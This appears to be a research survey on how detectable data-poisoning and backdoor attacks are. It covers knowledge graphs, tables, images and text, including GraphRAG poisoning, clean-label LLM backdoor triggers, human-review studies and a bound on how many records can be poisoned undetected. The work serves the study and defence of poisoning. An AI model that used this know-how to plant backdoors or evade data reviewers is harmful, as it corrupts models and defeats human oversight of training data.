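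The timing of the check also matters, because retraining on the poisoned graph rewards the victim's model for scoring the added facts highly. A moderator who screens the graph with the new model will probably find those facts more plausible than before. The definition avoids this by using s_F, the score from the clean graph, but a moderator whose graph is already poisoned doesn't have a clean model to use.

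A fairer test would measure the risk with something the attacker did not optimise against, such as a different type of model, a set of rules or a panel of readers. Otherwise the attacker satisfies the constraint by construction, and the result is little evidence of whether other observers would notice the edits.

### True facts that look false

A plausibility score reflects how well a fact fits the patterns in the graph, and some true facts fit poorly. If the graph's only facts about Arnold Schwarzenegger concern films, a model trained on it has little basis for giving (Arnold Schwarzenegger, held office, Governor of California) a high score. Training can make this worse, because training programs can usually pick any fact absent from the graph as a false example, including a true fact that nobody has entered yet.

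The implausible targets in the experiments by Banerjee and colleagues came from the test data, so the benchmark counts them as true. An honest contributor who submitted one would be adding a fact with a high exposure risk.

A moderator could reject every low-scoring fact, but losing the true ones among them can be harmful. When Memariani and colleagues altered facts from different parts of the score range, the most harmful alterations in the three denser graphs were mostly to facts with middling to high scores. In the two sparse graphs, NELL-995-h100 and WN18RR, altering low-scoring facts often did the most damage. They reason that an entity in a sparse graph may have only a few facts, so each one matters even if the model scores it low. A filter based on plausibility would tend to remove these facts.

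How much a plausibility constraint hinders the attacker depends on the goal. In the availability attack by Zhao and colleagues, the added facts should ideally be as implausible as possible, because the attacker wants to teach the model bad patterns. A low risk budget would limit this. Memariani and colleagues suggest a compromise as future work, in which the attacker deletes an influential true fact and adds a false one with a high score.

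### Facts that are suspicious only together

Suppose an attacker adds Lyon, Turin and Porto as birthplaces for the same person. Each might have a plausibility of 0.9 on its own, so the summed risk is 0.3 and the largest risk is 0.1. A moderator who sees the three facts side by side will know that at least two are false.

The general definition can handle this, because ρ(A) may be any function of the whole set, and Banerjee and colleagues allow for risks that depend on earlier additions. Only their experiments are limited to sums and maxima. One natural choice is to score each fact given the graph and the facts already added. If p is a true probability, the product

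> p(f₁ | F) · p(f₂ | F, f₁) · p(f₃ | F, f₁, f₂)

is the probability that all three facts hold. The first factor might be 0.9, but the second would be close to zero, since people are born in one place.

A link-prediction model might not produce these numbers. Retraining TransE with Lyon as the birthplace pulls the person's vector towards one that fits Lyon. If Turin and Porto have vectors similar to Lyon's, they may then score higher than before. To notice the contradiction, the moderator needs a rule that people have only one birthplace, or a model that can represent such a rule.

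*GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) describes a contradiction of this kind in data that a system consults when answering questions, rather than in training data. In GraphRAG, a language model looks up answers in a knowledge graph built from documents. The attack adds a competing version of an existing fact, with one entity swapped for another of the same type. In the paper's example, the original text lists DLL injection as a technique used by the Stuxnet malware, and the planted text lists process hollowing instead. The planted fact is believable on its own. But when GraphRAG retrieved both descriptions, it could detect the inconsistency, so the attack also had to supply a time order that gave the substitute priority.

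### Semantic constraints on facts

A moderator can check facts against rules instead of scoring them. One common rule restricts the types of entities in a relation. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the head of "hasJob" should be a person, and the entities joined by "locatedIn" should be places. A rule is a risk function that assigns 0 to a fact that passes and a value above the budget to a fact that fails.

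Type rules and model scores miss different false edits. A type rule rejects (France, capital of, Paris) because France is not a city, while DistMult cannot distinguish this triple from the true fact. The same rule accepts (Paris, capital of, Norway), which a good link-prediction model might reject. A rule also gives the moderator a reason for the rejection, and an attacker cannot change the rule by poisoning the model. However, someone has to write the rule and keep the list of types correct.

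*MaSS* (2023) includes semantic constraints in a poisoning attack. The attacker wants the trained model to predict a particular false fact but does not know which model the victim will use. The attack adds a path of facts that suggests the false one. To make the model predict that Ana lives in Oslo, for instance, an attacker might add that she works for a certain firm and that the firm is based in Oslo. An algorithm searches for paths that promote the false fact, satisfy the semantic constraints, and leave the model's answers to other queries unchanged. The paper tests the attack by training six link-prediction models on poisoned data.

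According to the theory in *MaSS*, the plausibility of the facts along the path determines how often the attack succeeds. If more plausible paths work better, the attacker can keep the facts plausible without making the attack less effective, which would be a problem for a moderator who relies on plausibility alone.

A false fact can be close in meaning to the target and still be absurd, so semantic closeness is not the same as plausibility, although both can involve comparing meanings. *LLMAtKGE* (2025) uses a language model to choose which facts to attack and to explain the choice. It shortens the list of candidates by turning facts into vectors and keeping those most similar to the target. The aim is to make the attack more effective, because similar facts are more likely to support the target.

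### Records in a table

In a table, such as a register of patients, one record holds many values, and an attacker may change any of them. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, list seven properties that an imperceptible change should have:

| Property | What it requires | Needs the original record? |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | The new record is close to the old one | Yes |
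| Sparsity | Few values change | Yes |
| Deviation | The record still fits the data's distribution | Yes, as defined |
| Sensitivity | Values that normally vary little change little | Yes |
| Immutability | Fixed attributes, such as date of birth, stay the same | Yes |
| Feasibility | Each value is possible in practice | No |
| Interdependency | Related values agree with one another | No |

The last column matters for poisoning because an invented patient that an attacker adds to the training data has no original record to be compared with. Only feasibility and interdependency can therefore be checked in their current form.

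Deviation looks like a third candidate, but the formula that He and colleagues use doesn't quite measure it. They take the Mahalanobis distance between the altered record x̂ and the original x:

> √[(x̂ − x) V⁻¹ (x̂ − x)ᵀ],

where V records how much each attribute varies and how the attributes vary together. This does account for correlations. Take two attributes with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 1 gives a distance of about 1.03, while raising one and lowering the other gives 4.47. But the formula measures the size of the change, not how unusual the result is. If ages average 40 with a standard deviation of 10, changing an age from 60 to 40 gives a distance of 2, even though the new value is the most typical one possible. To measure the plausibility of a new record, replace x with the average record.

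The experiments show why the last two properties are needed. He and colleagues ran five evasion attacks on models trained on five datasets, including COMPAS, which records defendants and their predicted risk of reoffending. One attack, DeepFool, changed a man's age from 80 to 18 but left his age category at "Greater than 45". Each value is possible, but the combination is not. In another case, DeepFool changed the age from 83 to 18 and the category to "Less than 25", a match that He and colleagues attribute to chance. That record passes the consistency check but is still implausible, because it gives an 18-year-old 38 prior offences.

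In a knowledge graph, the age and the age category would be two separate facts, each believable alone. In a table they are in the same row, so a moderator who checks one record at a time will see them together. The way a dataset divides information into records therefore partly determines which edits are suspicious only in combination.

Judgments of feasibility, like plausibility scores, can reject values that are unusual but real. In the diabetes dataset, the attack LowProFool raised the body mass index of two patients from about 30 to 67.10, and He and colleagues call the value for one of them unrealistic. Both patients ended up with the same value, which suggests that the attack stopped at the highest value in the dataset, in which case a real patient had that index.

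None of the five attacks had a mechanism to keep values feasible or consistent. He et al. also report a trade-off between success and imperceptibility, but it did not appear in every case. Against a neural network on an income dataset, the C&W attack had about a third of the deviation of FGSM, a simpler attack, but succeeded on only 45% of records, compared with 85% for FGSM. Against logistic regression on a diabetes dataset, both attacks succeeded on 75% of records, and C&W had less than a quarter of FGSM's deviation.

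Newer work on tabular data has also focused on test inputs. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) argues that limits on distance do not preserve correlations between attributes or the boundaries between categories. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark for such attacks, scores them on sparsity, proximity, deviation and sensitivity, but not on feasibility or interdependency, the properties that carry over most directly to invented training records.

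### Likelihood as a score for text

For text, the closest equivalent of a plausibility score is the probability that a language model gives to each word wᵢ, given the words before it. The average surprise over n words is

> ρ(text) = −(1/n) ∑ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁),

and raising e to this power gives the perplexity. A filter based on this score should find gibberish easily. False statements are harder, because a long document dilutes them. Suppose a 500-word article has an average surprise of 3, and the attacker replaces one word with a false one that adds 7 to the total. The average rises to 3.014 and the perplexity from 20.1 to 20.4, a difference that no filter could use. Looking for the single most surprising word instead would flag many ordinary names and numbers.

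Fluent text also scores higher on likelihood, so a clumsy but honest writer may look more suspicious than an attacker who writes well. Neither Souly and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues used a likelihood filter in their experiments on poisoned pretraining text.

Some recent papers on text attacks still base their claims of stealth on the size of the edits. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) rewrites a small number of passages so that GraphRAG builds a distorted knowledge graph from them, and describes the attack as hard to detect because the changes are few and compact. *GraphRAG under Fire* avoids planting one long text that repeats every targeted question, partly because the length would make it less stealthy. Both attacks alter documents that the system looks up, so even if a likelihood filter worked against them, that would not show how well it works on training data.

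## Preserving meaning and passing human inspection

A fluent, plausible edit can still change the correct answer. Suppose a film review labeled "positive" contains the sentence "I would gladly watch it again". If an attacker replaces "gladly" with "hardly", the sentence still reads naturally, but the review is now negative. If the attacker writes "gl4dly" instead, which also changes only one word, most readers will notice, but the review is as positive as before.

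Research on attacks often uses "imperceptible" to mean both that an edit preserves meaning and that it passes human inspection, but these properties matter for different reasons. The attack gets caught if someone notices the edit. Meaning matters because a model that changes its output in response to an edit has made a mistake only if the correct answer stayed the same.

### Graphs with a known right answer

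Anyone can read the altered review and say whether it is still positive. It is much harder to say how many false citations it takes before a biology paper looks like a physics paper. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, therefore used artificial graphs from a contextual stochastic block model, a recipe in which every probability is known:

1. Flip a fair coin to assign each node to one of two classes.
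2. Draw the node's features from a normal distribution centred on the mean of its class. The two means are K standard deviations apart.
3. Connect each pair of nodes with probability p if they belong to the same class and q if they don't.

Their graphs had 1,000 nodes with 21 features each. They set p to 0.63% and q to 0.15% to match Cora, so a node has on average about three neighbours in its own class and fewer than one in the other. K determines how well the features predict a node's class. At K = 0.1, the best possible classifier is right 50.8% of the time from the features alone, barely better than chance, and 89.7% of the time if it also uses the edges. At K = 5, it is right 99.3% of the time from the features alone.

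This best possible classifier, called the Bayes classifier, picks the class that is more probable given everything visible in the graph. Each neighbour in a class multiplies the odds for that class by p/q, or 4.2. Missing edges also carry a little information, but it nearly cancels out when the classes are about the same size. At K = 1, typical features multiply the odds for the true class by about 1.65. A node with three neighbours in its own class and one in the other therefore has odds of 4.2² × 1.65, or about 29 to 1, in favour of its own class. Each false edge to the other class divides these odds by 4.2, so three false edges reduce them to 6.9, then 1.7, then 0.4, at which point the other class is more likely.

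### When a model should change its answer

Gosch and colleagues use the Bayes classifier as a reference, g. The semantic content of the graph has changed for a node if g assigns the node a different class after the edits. They then compare g with the model under attack, f, on nodes where the two agreed before the edits. There are four possible outcomes:

| | f keeps its answer | f changes its answer |
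|---|---|---|
| **g keeps its answer** | f is correctly robust | Adversarial example: f has made an error |
| **g changes its answer** | Over-robust example: f has missed a real change | f has followed the evidence |

Ordinary robustness tests count both cases in the right-hand column as successful attacks and both cases in the left-hand column as successful defences.

Gosch and colleagues tested how often the usual budgets allow a change of content by adding new nodes to their graphs and connecting each to Δ nodes of the other class. The table gives the percentage of new nodes for which this changed the Bayes classifier's prediction.

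| K | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 3 | Δ = 4 | Δ = node's degree | Δ = degree + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.3 | 35.9 | 58.5 | 76.5 | 75.7 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 31.2 | 53.8 | 73.0 | 60.0 | 100 |
| 1 | 9.1 | 25.7 | 46.8 | 66.6 | 55.4 | 99.4 |
| 1.5 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 38.2 | 58.1 | 49.1 | 92.9 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 14.1 | 28.8 | 47.0 | 39.6 | 80.5 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 6.2 | 14.3 | 25.7 | 21.9 | 51.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 24.8 |
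| 5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 9.1 |

The 99.4% at K = 1 follows almost directly from the recipe. Even if all of a node's original neighbours belong to its own class, a budget of its degree plus two leaves it with two more neighbours in the other class than in its own. The edges then favour the other class by 4.2², or about 18 to 1. Fewer than one node in a hundred has features that favour its true class strongly enough to outweigh this.

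These figures count nodes for which some permitted edit changes the content, so 99.4% is a share of nodes, not of edits. The same budgets also allow true adversarial examples. But degree plus two is the budget Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack, and with a budget this large, a changed prediction is not enough to show that the model was at fault.

Preserving degrees doesn't prevent a change of content either, as the swap of words between a biology paper and a physics paper showed. Gosch and colleagues get the same result by taking one edge within each of two classes and swapping endpoints between the two edges, which shifts each node's odds by a factor of about 18. Repeating this swap can turn a graph with strong homophily into one where most edges join different classes. Gosch and colleagues also argue informally that an attacker can leave homophily nearly unchanged by choosing nodes of the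 other class whose features resemble the target's.

### Over-robustness

Suppose a model withstands ten edge changes at a node, but the Bayes classifier changes its answer after seven. The last three changes count in the model's favour in an ordinary test, although the model should have responded to them. Gosch and colleagues measure this share of unwanted robustness as

> R_over = 1 − R(f, g) / R(f),

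where R(f) is the number of changes the model withstands relative to the node's degree, averaged over nodes, and R(f, g) counts only changes that preserve the content. In the example, R_over is 30%.

Every graph neural network tested was over-robust. With a budget equal to the node's degree and K = 0.5, over-robustness made up 30.3% of the measured robustness of a standard graph neural network. The figure depends heavily on the attack. The 30.3% comes from a weak attack that connected the target to nodes of the other class with the most similar features. Under Nettack, a stronger attack, the figure was 11.4%.

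A network that ignores edges is unaffected by any number of edge changes, so it gets a perfect score on an ordinary robustness test. At K = 0.1, where the features are almost uninformative, 43% of its robustness was over-robustness. Label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges, had the lowest over-robustness of the methods tested. Adding it to the standard network lowered the network's over-robustness from 30.3% to 20.9% without reducing accuracy.

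Real graphs rarely have a reference classifier. On Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues connected test papers to papers on a single other topic. Half the papers with one genuine neighbour kept their predicted topic after more than ten false edges. In the artificial graphs with K up to 3, by contrast, the Bayes classifier's prediction switched, on average, after at most as many changes as the node had neighbours. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most robust quarter of the predictions on Cora-ML are over-robust.

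Another possible explanation is that the words in a paper's abstract are enough to identify its topic. The model would then be right to ignore ten odd citations, just as the Bayes classifier mostly ignores edges at K = 5. The artificial graphs can't determine which explanation is correct, because the results on them depend on K, which nobody has measured for Cora-ML. They also have only two classes, and each edge in them depends only on the classes of its two nodes, whereas a real paper often cites several papers that cite one another.

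### Following false data is not always an error

In the artificial graphs, the coin flip fixes a node's class before it has any edges, so false edges can't change the class, only what anyone could infer about it. The words of the film review determine whether it is positive or negative, so changing them changes its true class. A model that changes its answer has responded correctly to its input in both cases, but the new answer is true only for the review.

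All the edits in these experiments were made at test time, so the percentages may not carry over to poisoning, but the distinction does. In the earlier example, an attacker adds false facts about Ana's employer to make a knowledge-graph model predict that she lives in Oslo. Most people who saw only those facts would also guess Oslo. The attack has succeeded, but the model's prediction is reasonable given the false data. The maintainer needs to check the facts rather than make the model more robust, because a model that ignored these facts would also ignore them if Ana really took the job.

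Other poisoning attacks do cause errors in this sense. For example, altered training pictures can make a model classify an untouched photograph of a fish as a dog. The photograph still shows a fish, so the attacker has changed nothing that bears on the correct answer. An evaluation of a poisoning attack should therefore specify whether the edits changed the evidence about the target.

### Clean-label poisoning

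Reviewers of training data often check only whether each label is right, and clean-label attacks are designed to pass this check. The altered record can differ in meaning from the original as long as its label fits the new text. For example, "I would hardly watch it again" is a valid training example if its label is "negative", whatever the original sentence said.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced the name. Their attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular picture t, such as a fish, and starts from an ordinary picture b of the other class, such as a dog. The attacker then looks for a picture x that minimises

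> ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β·‖x − b‖²,

where φ(x) is the network's internal representation of x just before its final layer. The first term pulls x towards the fish in that representation, and the second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog. A reviewer sees a dog and labels it "dog". When the victim retrains the final layer, the boundary between the classes shifts to put x on the dog side, and the fish next to it goes along.

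In an experiment with 1,800 clean training pictures, a single poisoned picture was enough to make the model misclassify the target in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2%. The attack was easy here because the retrained layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training pictures (1,801), so it was certain to fit the poisoned one. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained a whole network, they needed about 50 poisoned pictures, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, to reach success rates of up to 60%.

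Backdoor attacks on images originally relied on wrong labels. The attacker stamped a small pattern on various pictures and labelled them all, say, "bird". Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed how easily a reviewer could find these pictures. They poisoned 100 of 50,000 training pictures, then used a classifier trained on 1,024 trusted pictures to rank the full set by how badly each label fitted. The 300 worst included about 20 poisoned pictures with plainly wrong labels, while a random 300 would include fewer than one poisoned picture on average.

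Stamping the pattern on pictures of real birds doesn't work, because the model can recognise a bird without it. Tsipras and colleagues therefore first altered the pictures slightly to make the birds harder for a model to recognise, so that it relied on the pattern instead. They also made the pattern fainter. They call an attack label-consistent if every poisoned picture looks correctly labelled to a person.

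That definition covers what a picture shows but not whether it looks tampered with, so a bird with a black-and-white square in the corner still counts as a bird. A picture that passes the label check may still be caught by an automated one. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) points out that Shafahi and colleagues' poisoned pictures change noticeably in the network's internal representation, and its defence compares each picture with its neighbours in that representation.

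### Pixel distance and perception

Clean-label attacks on images usually rely on a small pixel distance to keep a picture looking the same to people. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested this assumption in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. Rotating or shifting a picture slightly hardly changes how it looks but can alter nearly every pixel value, so two pictures can look alike without a small distance between them. In one pair of examples, at least 3,010 of 3,072 values differed.

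In a test of whether a small distance is sufficient, 399 people labeled small test pictures. One group saw the originals. Another saw ordinary adversarial examples, which are meant to mislead only a model. The last group saw pictures altered about as much, but meant to mislead people as well. The table gives the share of correct labels.

| Distance and size of change | Originals | Meant to mislead a model | Meant to mislead people too |
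|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed: about 4–5% (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Square root of summed squared changes: 6 (objects) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Largest change to any value: 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 (objects) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

So the same budget allows edits that leave a digit readable and edits that turn it into a different one. People who saw the misleading digits were nearly as confident as those who saw the originals, averaging 4.19 out of 5 versus 4.47. Sharif and colleagues did not ask whether the pictures looked altered, but the high confidence suggests that many viewers saw a normal digit. The researchers edited these digits by hand, so the result shows that the budget permits such edits but not that attacks typically make them.

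Structural similarity, which compares local patterns of light and contrast, has faults too. It was 0.95 out of 1 for two portraits with different faces, but only 0.36 for a picture of a horse and a slightly transformed copy. In a behavioural experiment, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that neither pixel distances nor structural similarity matched people's judgments of when two pictures become just noticeably different. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) collected human ratings of altered pictures for testing alternative measures, and compared fifteen such measures.

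A popular replacement is LPIPS, which compares two pictures by a neural network's internal responses to them, with weights fitted to human judgments. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses it in place of a pixel budget. But an attacker can exploit the network's blind spots, as with plausibility scores. *E-LPIPS* (2019) constructs pairs of pictures that look different to people but that LPIPS rates as close, and pairs that look alike but that it rates as far apart. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) instead asks a person to judge the candidates during the search. This needed only a few rounds per picture, but would be laborious for a large set of poisoned pictures.

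### Can readers spot altered text?

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports the largest human test of altered text, a survey of 378 people. The altered texts were test inputs, not training data, and came from nine published attacks that replace words in film and service reviews. Each participant first read five altered and five original texts, one at a time, labelled each as positive or negative, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

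Participants suspected 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals. They gave the expected label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the originals. The results for each attack show how far the two properties can come apart:

| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected alteration |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
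| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |

BAE's texts were among the least suspicious, but readers assigned them the original label only slightly more often than chance. Kuleshov's texts nearly always kept their meaning, yet readers suspected almost two thirds of them. Across the nine attacks, the correlation between the two columns is only about 0.1, so neither measure can replace the other.

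Readers found texts with more altered words more suspicious, but were no more likely to mislabel them. Capping the number of altered words may therefore limit how odd a text looks, at least in these reviews of up to 50 words, without preserving its meaning.

An earlier study, *TextBugger* (2018), reported better results for attackers. In it, 297 crowd workers labelled test inputs, and 94.9% of the altered texts kept their original label. The study covered a single attack, and a high rate of correct labels shows only that the meaning survived.

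*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposes a formal limit based on such judgments, under which a text is non-suspicious if at most a share ε of the judges call it altered. Setting ε to zero would be too strict, because people also suspect genuine texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest aiming for 21.4%, the rate at which they found that people suspected original texts.

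These detection rates would be less useful to someone reviewing training data. Half the texts in the first part of the survey were altered, while a poisoned dataset may contain 1% or less. Among 1,000 reviews, 10 of them altered, readers with the same error rates would flag about 6 altered reviews and 212 genuine ones. They would have to check about 35 false alarms for each altered review they found.

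### Reviewing poisoned training data

Studies of people reviewing training data are newer and fewer. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) records separately whether an attack's labels would pass manual inspection and whether its authors tested if people or programs could detect it. A paper can claim that its labels would pass inspection without having tested whether the attack can be detected.

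In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, You and Lowd (2025) used human annotators to compare clean-label backdoors in a dataset of film reviews, where the attacker poisons 5% of the training texts. The annotators tried to identify the poisoned texts and rated their subtlety from 1 to 5. ParaScore is an automated measure of paraphrase quality.

| Attack | What the trigger is | ParaScore | Subtlety rated by people | Poisoned texts that people missed |
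|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addsent | A fixed, out-of-place phrase | 0.939 | 2.84 | 22.1% |
| SynBkd | An unusual sentence structure | 0.911 | 2.69 | 37.9% |
| LLMBkd | The style of a tweet, with hashtags | 0.884 | 2.81 | 54.3% |
| AttrBkd | Informal wording only | 0.906 | 2.92 | 64.3% |

Addsent received the best ParaScore, even though people caught it more often than any other attack. It inserts "I watch this 3D movie" into the middle of a review, which leaves most of the original words in place but is hard to overlook. AttrBkd, You and Lowd's own attack, rewrites the whole text, turning "routine, harmless diversion and little else" into "It's just a chill, low-key distraction and that's about it." It changes far more words than Addsent, but people missed it almost three times as often.

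Even so, annotators caught more than a third of AttrBkd's texts. At a poisoning rate of 5%, this dataset would contain about 346 poisoned texts, so annotators with the same success rate would find over 120 if they read them all. Whether they would recognise an attack depends on how many ordinary informal reviews they also flagged. *SteganoBackdoor* (2025) describes a pilot test closer to real conditions. Six doctoral students looked for poison in 100 training sentences without knowing whether there was any. Two found the single poisoned sentence, but the paper rightly draws no conclusions from so few people.

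Images can be harder to judge. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports a test in which 20 people tried to pick the poisoned image from groups of five training images. The test used 200 groups for each of three datasets. The participants knew what backdoor triggers typically look like and that each group contained exactly one poisoned image, but their choices were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, which fails 80% of the time.

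This is a demanding test of the attack because participants had to choose, even if they were reluctant to report what they noticed. Knowing that one picture in five is poisoned also makes the task easier than searching a whole dataset. But the participants could not compare the pictures with the unaltered originals, and the result does not show whether a program could detect the poisoning.

A language model can read far more training text than a person. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tests one as a reviewer. The model examines the dataset, writes instructions for finding suspicious examples, applies them to each example, and removes those it flags. In a second version, the researchers replace the model's instructions with a full description of the attack, such as one that subtly promotes a favourable view of Catholicism. A real maintainer would have less information than this reviewer, so the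 second version gives a useful upper limit on what this kind of inspection can achieve.

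## Indistinguishability from clean data

A filter, a plausibility score and a human reviewer are each only one test. An attack can pass every test that anyone has tried and fail the next one, as the graph backdoor UGBA did. The strictest definition of unnoticeability therefore requires that no observer, using any possible test, can tell altered data from clean data much better than by guessing. A weaker version considers only the tests that an observer could finish in a reasonable time.

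### The best possible test

The definition compares two probability distributions over whole datasets. Let P be the distribution of datasets that honest collection would produce, and Q the distribution after the attack. The observer sees one dataset and must decide which distribution it came from. In line with Kerckhoffs' principle, suppose the observer knows both P and Q.

Any test then amounts to a set A of datasets that the observer would call altered. The test raises a false alarm with probability P(A) and catches an attack with probability Q(A). If clean and altered datasets are equally likely beforehand, the observer is right with probability

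> ½·[1 − P(A)] + ½·Q(A) = ½ + ½·[Q(A) − P(A)].

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The observer does best by putting into A every dataset that is more likely under Q than under P, and for this choice Q(A) − P(A) equals TV. So

> best accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2.

An observer can only guess when the total variation (TV) distance is 0, and the best test is always right when it is 1. Attacks are usually much rarer than clean datasets, so an observer can be right most of the time by never raising an alarm. TV is still informative in that case, because no test can catch a larger share of attacks than its false-alarm rate, P(A), plus TV. With a TV of 0.10 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, for example, no test catches more than 11% of attacks.

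Checking data against a limit on a noticeability measure, such as a degree statistic, is a test for poisoning. An attack with a small TV is therefore hard to detect with any such measure, including those not yet devised. An observer who is right 80% of the time has shown that TV is at least 0.6, but if an observer fails, a different test might still detect the attack. Experiments can therefore refute a claim of indistinguishability, but establishing one takes a proof, which requires a description of P that researchers rarely have.

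The distance also depends on how much clean data varies. If the observer has an exact copy of the original, P assigns all its probability to one dataset, and a single edit brings TV to 1. Filler's dissertation on hiding messages in pictures gives the digits of π as an example of data in which nobody could hide anything, since any change breaks a known pattern.

### Twenty poisoned records in 10,000

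Suppose a dataset has 10,000 independent records, and the attacker replaces each one with probability ε = 0.002. On average, 20 records are poisoned. How close Q is to P depends on what the poisoned records look like.

Let p(x) be the probability that a clean record has the value x, and r(x) the probability that a poisoned record has it. The chi-square divergence of the poison from clean data is

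> χ² = ∑ r(x)² / p(x) − 1.

The χ² divergence of poisoned records from clean ones is 0 if both have the same distribution, and it grows as the poison concentrates on values that are rare in clean data. If half of the clean records and all of the poisoned records have some attribute, and the two groups are otherwise alike, then χ² is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1.

A record in the altered dataset follows the mixture (1 − ε)p + εr, which differs from p by ε(r − p). The divergence squares this difference, so for one record it is ε²χ². For independent records, 1 plus the divergence multiplies from record to record, so the divergence for a dataset of n records is (1 + ε²χ²)ⁿ − 1. TV is at most half the square root of that:

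> TV ≤ ½·√[(1 + ε²χ²)ⁿ − 1].

TV is half the average absolute value of Q/P − 1 under P, and an average absolute value is never larger than the square root of the average square. With χ² = 1, the expression in the square brackets is about 0.041, so TV is at most about 0.10 and no test exceeds about 55% accuracy.

In clean data, about 5,000 records have the attribute, with a standard deviation of 50. The attack raises the expected number by only 10, or a fifth of a standard deviation, because half of the 20 replaced records would have had the attribute anyway. The table repeats the calculation for rarer attributes, again assuming that every poisoned record has the attribute.

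| Clean records with the attribute | χ² | Expected number, clean | Expected number, altered | Accuracy of the best test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5,000 | 5,010 | 54% |
| 10% | 9 | 1,000 | 1,018 | 62% |
| 1% | 99 | 100 | 120 | 83% |
| None | Infinite | 0 | 20 | Almost 100% |

In the last row, the poison lies where clean data never fall, so a single poisoned record proves that an attack took place. The observer misses the attack only if the attacker happens to poison no records, which has a probability of 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. The expected number of edits is 20 in every row.

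### The square-root scaling

When TV is small, the bound is close to ½·ε·√(nχ²). Writing k = εn for the expected number of poisoned records gives

> TV ≤ about k·√χ² / (2√n).

An attacker who wants to keep TV below δ can therefore poison about 2δ·√(n/χ²) records. With δ = 0.1 and χ² = 1, this is 20 records in 10,000, 200 in a million, or 2,000 in 100 million. When the dataset is 100 times larger, the attacker can poison only ten times as many records, so the share they can poison falls by a factor of ten.

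If the attacker keeps the share at 0.2% instead, the attack becomes easier to detect as the dataset grows, because the shift in the count grows with n and the random variation only with √n. For the attribute that half the clean records have, the best accuracy rises from 54% at 10,000 records to 84% at a million. At 100 million, the shift is 20 standard deviations. Detectability therefore changes with the size of the dataset whether the attacker fixes the number of edits or their share.

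Larger datasets favour the attacker if the number of poisoned records needed stays about the same, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, while the number that can go undetected grows with √n. But this holds only if χ² is moderate. The poisoned documents in those experiments paired a trigger phrase with gibberish, which clean text hardly ever does, so an observer who knew the phrase might need to find only one of them to detect the poisoning.

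The derivation assumes independence both among the clean records and in the attacker's choice of which to poison. Dependence between records can help the observer. Suppose a social network stores each friendship in both friends' lists, and the attacker adds a name to only one of them. Each list may look ordinary, but the mismatch reveals the edit. Dependence can also help the attacker. If the share of records with some attribute varies between 45% and 55% from one honest dataset to the next, ten extra cases are hard to notice.

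Graphs violate the assumption because their edges depend on one another. For example, two papers that cite the same third paper are more likely than average to cite each other. The artificial graphs of Gosch and colleagues are simpler, since their edges are independent once the classes of the nodes are known. With 500 nodes in each class and a 0.15% probability of an edge between any two nodes in different classes, such a graph has about 375 edges between classes, with a standard deviation of 19. If an attacker adds 20 more at random, an observer who knows the classes and counts these edges can correctly judge whether the graph was altered about 70% of the time. But an attacker with a particular target has to put the edges near it. All 20 would be obvious if they were attached to one node, since a node normally has fewer than one neighbour in the other class.

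### From counting changes to measuring detectability

Steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking data, has changed its measure of stealth in a similar way. In its standard setting, two prisoners, Alice and Bob, exchange pictures that a warden inspects. Alice hides a message to Bob by altering an ordinary picture, called the cover, and the warden tries to tell altered pictures from ordinary ones.

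One early aim was to make as few changes as possible. Filler describes a method that Crandall introduced in 1998, which hides three binary digits in seven pixels by changing at most one of them. Giving each digit its own pixel would take 1.5 changes on average. Making fewer changes of the same kind makes a picture safer, but the kind of change also matters. A simple way to hide a digit is to overwrite the last binary digit of a pixel's value, which can only raise even values and only lower odd ones. If Alice instead raises or lowers the value by one at random, she makes the same number of changes, but without this asymmetry the message is much harder to detect. Later methods banned changes in conspicuous places, and then assigned each possible change a penalty, much like the exposure risk of a false fact.

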